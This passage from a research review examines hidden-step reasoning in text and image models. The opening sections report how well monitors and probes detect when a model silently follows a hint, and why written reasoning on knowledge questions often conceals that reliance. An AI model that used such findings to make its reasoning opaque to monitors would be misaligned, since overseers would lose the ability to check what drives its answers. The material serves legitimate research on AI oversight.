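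| Arithmetic, no steps | 0.87 | | | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic, CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic, SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic, written steps | 0.92 | | | 0.91 |
| Everyday knowledge, no steps | 0.71 | | | 0.94 |
| Everyday knowledge, CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | | 0.91 |
| Everyday knowledge, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Everyday knowledge, written steps | 0.68 | | | 0.81 |

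In arithmetic, logit-lens text improved the monitors of hidden-step models until they did almost as well as the monitor that read written steps. Written steps help the monitor because they often contradict an answer copied from the hint. In one example, the written steps end in 80, but the model answers 60. The last written step differed from the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others.

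On everyday knowledge questions, written reasoning rarely revealed that the model had relied on a hint, because it can make several answers sound plausible. Ferreira and colleagues found support for this explanation when they replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The logit lens didn't help with these questions. One reason may be that models don't need their hidden steps for question answering, as both Cui and colleagues and *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found.

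Text from SIM-CoT's decoder hardly helped with either task, although the decoder had learned to write the labeled steps. For everyday knowledge questions, the decoder produced nearly the same sentence every time. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model correctly answered Fort Knox, but most of the decoded steps were about people going on vacation in a house. For arithmetic, the decoder produced proper equations, but they were often repetitive or irrelevant. The decoder may have been guessing plausible steps from vague states.

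The probe at the answer was the best monitor in most cases, but it may have detected something simpler than reliance on a hint. Because every hint was correct, a model counted as relying on one exactly when it followed the hint on a question it would otherwise have got wrong. A monitor can therefore do well by detecting which questions are too hard for the model. This probably explains how one monitor reached 0.87 in arithmetic from only the question and answer of a model that used no steps. Wrong hints would better test whether a monitor detects the influence of the hint itself.

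The probes still scored 0.85 or more on new arithmetic problems, but on questions about social situations, CODI's probe fell to 0.74 and SIM-CoT's to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

### What an overseer can learn from a readable step

If a decoder reads 1200 from a hidden state, the overseer knows that the state contains information related to that value. This can expose a problem, as the contradictions in arithmetic did, but the value may not come from hidden reasoning. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with fixed filler tokens in place of hidden states that feed into one another. The logit lens recovered correct intermediate results from this model more often than from CODI. Shen and colleagues had observed that CODI alternates between meaningful and meaningless states, but the same alternation appeared in a model trained only on written steps. In every model, the order of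 the decoded values matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

Failing to decode the 1200 doesn't prove that the model didn't use it, either. In Ouali and colleagues' experiments, CODI's answers followed the inserted hidden steps more often than a decoder could recover the values from those steps.

Only an intervention can show whether the model used the 1200. If replacing the hidden state that holds it doesn't change the answer, another state may hold a copy, so the next test is to replace all the hidden steps together. The result applies only to the kind of question tested. For example, SIM-CoT needed its hidden steps for most of the arithmetic problems it solved, but for hardly any of the logic puzzles.

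## Why image models ignore supervised hidden steps, and what makes them use one

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also learn to produce hidden steps. The labels for these steps usually come from an image instead of a written line. Researchers hope the model will form a "mental image" before it answers, as a person does when imagining a shape being turned around. Several groups have found that the answers hardly depend on these steps, just as the text models solved logic puzzles without their hidden steps. Because researchers can easily control what an image label contains, they have also been able to test why the steps matter so little.

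### From a crop to a target vector

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a kitchen and asked, "What color is the mug on the top shelf?" A vision encoder turns each patch of the photograph into a vector, and a language model takes these vectors and the question as input. The training data also include a box around the mug. VisCoT, the most common source of such boxes, has 438,000 questions with them.

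*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that turn such boxes or similar helper images into labels. LanteRn encodes the crop separately and averages its patch vectors into a few target vectors. LVR encodes the full photograph and uses the vectors for the boxed patches as targets. Monet trains a teacher model that is given the crop, then uses the teacher's hidden states as targets. ILVR gets its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model.

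As in Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, usually for 6 to 12 steps between a start marker and an end marker. The training loss adds a matching term to the answer term:

$$L = -\log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat{z}_k, z_k^*)$$

Here *x* is the photograph and question, *ẑ*ₖ is the model's own vector, and *z*ₖ\* is the target. The mismatch ℓ is either a squared distance or a cosine distance, which depends only on the vectors' directions. In the answer term, *z*ₖ is the true target for every model except Monet, which trains on its own vectors. A later stage, typically reinforcement learning, drops the matching term and rewards only the text.

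### Replacing the vectors

Viveiros and colleagues replaced the hidden steps with vectors from an unrelated picture, with noise or with zeros. They also tried leaving the steps out and supplying the true targets. The table shows percentage accuracy on VisCoT. "RL" marks models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Own vectors | True targets | Unrelated crop | Zeros | No vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
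| ILVR | 62 | 63 | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| LVR | 73 | 77 | 73 | 76 | 78 |
| LanteRn | 78 | 79 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, RL | 83 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Monet | 76 | 77 | 75 | 41 | 78 |
| Monet, RL | 83 | 86 | 81 | 85 | 83 |

LVR gained the most from the true targets, four points, but it gained five without the vectors. Monet scored 78% with no vectors, so its fall to 41% seems to be a disruption caused by the zeros.

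On two other benchmarks, BLINK and V\*, at least one of the four uninformative replacements always kept accuracy within two points of normal. This criterion makes it easy to conclude that a model ignores its vectors, because only the best replacement has to meet it and V\* has only 191 questions. The paper's significance test is biased the same way, because it counts a model as relying on its vectors only if they beat every replacement. These tests could therefore have missed small effects, but the VisCoT test used 3,000 questions and would have detected a large one.

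In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the vectors more useful by building targets that cover the whole image and add the patches most relevant to the question. Across six versions of three methods, including theirs, changing the contents of the vectors moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. When they copied vectors from one question's run into another's, the answer matched the first question's in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance.

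They then took the questions that a model answered correctly with its hidden steps and incorrectly without them. In most versions of ILVR and their own method, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly with nothing between the start and end markers. The markers may signal the model to switch to a different way of answering. But this selection picks out borderline questions, so almost any change to the input might have corrected some of the answers.

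### Why a crop goes unread

The answer loss rewards a model for reading a step only if doing so makes the answer easier to predict. We can write the benefit of a step *z* as

$$\text{gain}(z) = \min L_{\text{answer}}(x) - \min L_{\text{answer}}(x, z)$$

where each minimum is the lowest average answer loss that the model can reach from those inputs. For a model with unlimited computing power, the gain equals the information that *z* adds about the answer beyond *x*. That is zero for anything computed from the input, including the crop of the mug and the 1200 pages in the book problem.

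A step can also help by saving computation, because real models have a limited number of layers. The crop adds no information, since the mug is already in the photograph, and it saves little computation, since the model can usually find the mug with its ordinary attention. LanteRn's averaging also removes some of the detail.

Viveiros and colleagues checked this by removing the questions that a language model could answer without the picture, then training two new versions of LanteRn, one with the crop vectors and one with blank filler tokens in their place. Both scored 79%, even though the first had the true targets available at test time.

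Faulty labels may weaken the incentive further. If the crop shows a blue mug but the answer key says "red", reading the crop increases the loss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, examined the 125,000 examples used to train Monet, about 95% of which come from VisCoT. Many questions were ambiguous about which object they referred to, and some answers contradicted the crop. An automated filter kept only 17,000 examples.

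The matching loss can still change the accuracy of a model that ignores its hidden steps. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five variants of LVR on the same data. Corrupting the vectors changed accuracy on V\* by at most about four points, but accuracy with uncorrupted vectors ranged from 57.1% to 71.7% across the variants. They attribute this range to the matching loss adjusting weights that the model also uses to process the picture and produce the answer. An improvement after adding step labels is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the steps.

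The two variants that matched their targets most closely were also the least accurate. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.94 between closeness and accuracy, but that correlation depends on those two variants. Among the other three, a closer match went with slightly higher accuracy. A close match can therefore accompany a worse model, but these results don't establish that it usually does.

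### Masking the region and rotating a shape

If models ignore crops because the crops add no information, they should learn to use a label that does. Viveiros and colleagues tested this with LanteRn in two settings.

They first hid the relevant region of each input picture but still computed the target vectors from the original crop, so the targets added information that the input lacked. In the kitchen example, the input would show a blank patch on the shelf, and only the target vectors would encode the mug. The model scored 75% with the true targets and 59% to 61% with uninformative vectors, so it had learned to use the targets. It could not have produced them itself, because the region they encode was missing from its input.

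The other setting is a puzzle with Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation and has to apply the same rotation to another shape, choosing from four options. The targets come from a picture of the second shape, correctly rotated. The model could work this out from the input, so strictly speaking the targets add no information, but they save the model from doing the rotation. The researchers trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on 400.

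| Training data | True targets | Model's own vectors | Uninformative vectors | Trained with blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops | 79% | not reported | 78–80% | 79% |
| Relevant region masked | 75% | not reported | 59–61% | 59% |
| Shape rotation | 86% | 33% | 25–30% | 34% |

The model solved most of the puzzles when given the true targets, but its accuracy fell to near the 25% chance level when uninformative vectors replaced them. This supports the incentive explanation. However, when the model had to produce the vectors itself, it did no better than one trained with blank tokens.

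The rotation label is also almost the answer, because once the model has the rotated shape, it only needs to find the matching option. The paper's example question states the rotation, "270° clockwise", so the main work left is turning the shape. The label therefore moved nearly all the difficulty from the answer to the hidden step, which the model could not do.

### Producing the step

Viveiros and colleagues compared each model's vectors for 300 VisCoT questions with the targets for all 300. The correct target was the closest in 0.3% to 3.3% of cases, where chance is 0.3%. The vectors for different questions were nearly alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.98. The targets varied much more, with similarities of 0.22 to 0.60, except for Monet's, at 0.96. On the rotation puzzles, the model's vectors had a similarity of 0.98, and the correct target was never the closest.

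Li and colleagues found the same collapse across 100 inputs from five benchmarks. LVR's vectors became nearly identical by the second step and Monet's by about the fifth. Replacing all of Monet's vectors with one fixed vector changed its accuracy by a point or less on three benchmarks. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that the vectors should have represented. Given only the vectors, Monet did worse than a model guessing from the question's text.

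Part of the cause may be the matching loss. The single vector with the lowest expected squared distance from an uncertain target is the average of the possible targets:

$$\arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert v - z^* \rVert^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}[z^* \mid x]$$

A model that can't work out which way the shape should face will score best on this measure by producing a blend of all four orientations. These blends look much the same from one puzzle to the next. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

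Errors also accumulate, because each vector depends on the ones before it. The similarity between LVR's vectors and their targets fell from 0.48 at the first step to 0.43 at the seventh. When the researchers supplied the first six targets, the similarity at the seventh step returned to 0.48. Accumulated errors thus explain the decline, but even the first vector matched its target poorly.

Producing a hidden step and reading it are separate abilities, and a model can fail at either one alone. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, show this with two models whose hidden steps come from pictures of written solutions. One scored 43% normally, 1% when the researchers removed or scrambled its hidden steps, and 42% when they substituted steps from a different problem, so it needed plausible vectors in those positions but not the ones for the problem it was solving. In the other model, a decoder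 could recover intermediate reasoning from the hidden steps, yet accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% whatever the researchers replaced them with.

### Describing the image in words

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden steps with text. They had a language model describe each crop, or the difference between an original picture and an edited one, and trained a model, CapImagine, to write these descriptions before answering. CapImagine scored 85.9% on V\*, compared with 83.3% for Monet. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about complex real-world pictures, CapImagine scored 54.8% and Monet scored 46.9%.

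CapImagine was trained on the 17,000 filtered examples. Monet scored 79.6% on V\* when trained on the same examples, so better data do not explain the difference between the two models. The descriptions account for only about half of that difference. A version of CapImagine with a single placeholder token in place of each description scored 82.7%, and it did as well as the full version on one high-resolution benchmark.

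The descriptions did affect the answers. When another language model rewrote them to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This test is harsher than adding noise, because the altered text may come close to stating a wrong answer. The drop still shows that the model followed the descriptions even though it also had the picture to check them against.

Words may be easier to learn here than vectors because a model has to output a specific word, such as "red" or "blue", while a vector can lie halfway between the two.

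### Grounding the vectors in visual evidence

The most detailed attempt to repair hidden steps is ReaLVR, from *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026). It addresses a gap in LVR's training, which never compares the vectors the model produces on its own with the picture, because early training supplies the true targets as inputs and later reinforcement learning rewards only the text.

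ReaLVR adds such a loss during reinforcement learning. The model generates eight vectors by itself. For each one, the loss compares its similarity to the relevant region with its similarity to regions from other pictures:

$$g_k = \cos(\hat{z}_k, p^{+}) - \max_{p^-} \cos(\hat{z}_k, p^{-}) \qquad L_{\text{evidence}} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \max(0,\; 0.5 - g_k)$$

Here *p*⁺ is the average encoder vector for the region with the mug, and the *p*⁻ are 16 averages from other examples. Suppose a vector has a similarity of 0.6 to the mug and 0.5 to the closest wrong region. The margin *g*ₖ is then 0.1, and the loss is 0.4 times the weight *w*ₖ. A collapsed vector resembles many pictures about equally, so its margin is near or below zero. The ordinary matching loss doesn't compare the vector with wrong regions, so it can be fairly low for a blend.

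The weights *w*ₖ are larger for steps that receive more attention when the model processes the correct answer than when it processes its own wrong answers. This focuses training on vectors that seem to matter for the answer.

ReaLVR's average accuracy across five benchmarks was 63.7%, compared with 60.4% for LVR after reinforcement learning. The tests of dependence show a larger difference:

| Test | LVR | ReaLVR |
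|---|---|---|
| Correct both before and after an edit that changes the answer | 5–7% | 68–73% |
| Increase in the other picture's answer after exchanging all eight vectors | 5.8 points | 46.8 points |
| Fall in the correct answer's probability after replacing the eight vectors | 4 points | 11 points |

The first row covers edits such as changing a mug's color or removing an object. It overstates how insensitive LVR is to these edits, because the model received both pictures in one conversation, with its first answer still in context. LVR was right about 77% of the time on the original pictures and about 10% on the edited ones, so it may have repeated its first answer. A model with no hidden steps was right on both pictures 49% to 54% of the time.

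The exchange test is more convincing. Xiao and colleagues kept the original picture and question but inserted the vectors that the model had produced for the edited picture. With ReaLVR, the answer often changed to the one for the edited picture. Vectors from an unrelated picture had almost no such effect, so the change depended on what the vectors contained. The test doesn't show whether that was the mug's color, as evidence, or the finished answer.

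The third row shows that the model could still do much of the task without its hidden steps. Replacing the vectors lowered the probability of the correct answer only from 70% to 59%. In a separate test, skipping the hidden steps lowered accuracy by three points on average.

Benchmark scores alone would not show most of what the training changed. A version with unequal weights and a comparison with wrong regions averaged 63.6%, and a version with neither feature but the same total weight on the evidence loss averaged 61.5%. But the first version answered correctly for both pictures 59.2% of the time, compared with only 22.4% for the second.

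The vectors also remained unreadable as text. Xiao and colleagues used the logit lens to decode 376 vectors from a version built on the Gemma-3 language model, and all of them gave "<", the first character of the end marker.

### Closing the other routes

Another approach is to remove the bypass, as Park, Jung and Kang (2026) did in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*. Their model, CVRR, starts from the hidden states of the question after the earlier layers have combined them with the picture. It updates these states several times, using the picture again, and then discards the picture before answering, so only the final states pass information about the picture to the answer.

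CVRR scored 81.2% on V\*, slightly above the 79.6% of the model it was built from. When its final states were replaced with those from another example, it scored 14.0%. Park and colleagues also retrained six earlier hidden-step models with the other routes to the answer closed. None scored above 39.8%, close to the 37.2% of a CVRR variant that received no information from the image. Forcing the answer through a hidden step evidently does not teach a model to put the right content there.

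Even in CVRR, much of the visual work happens before the hidden steps begin. With its starting states alone, it scored 75.4% on V\*. The updates mattered more on MMVP, which has pairs of similar pictures. There, they raised the share of pairs with both answers correct from 22.7% to 52.7%. But CVRR trains only on answers, so an update need not correspond to a step that a person could name or check.

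### What a label has to offer

A model has a reason to rely on a hidden step only if there is a gain with vectors the model can produce itself. The crop labels failed even with the true targets. The rotation labels gave a large gain with the true targets but none with the model's own vectors. A useful label contains work that the model can't easily do on the way to the answer but can learn to do as a separate step. Several smaller rotations might meet this condition better than one picture of the finished shape, though the study did not test them.

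As a simple check on a new dataset, Viveiros and colleagues suggest comparing a model given the true targets with one trained on blank tokens. If the two score the same, the model gains little from using the labels. If the model given the true targets scores higher, the labels are worth using, but researchers still have to test whether a model can produce them.

ReaLVR complicates this account. Its labels also come from regions of the input, yet exchanging the vectors often changed its answers. A hidden step can therefore have some influence without adding information. Vectors that reliably distinguish one picture from another may be convenient enough for the model to use. But the model can still use the photograph instead, which would explain why skipping the steps reduced performance so little. To make a step necessary, the label has to supply information that the model can't readily get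 elsewhere, or the designers have to block its other sources.
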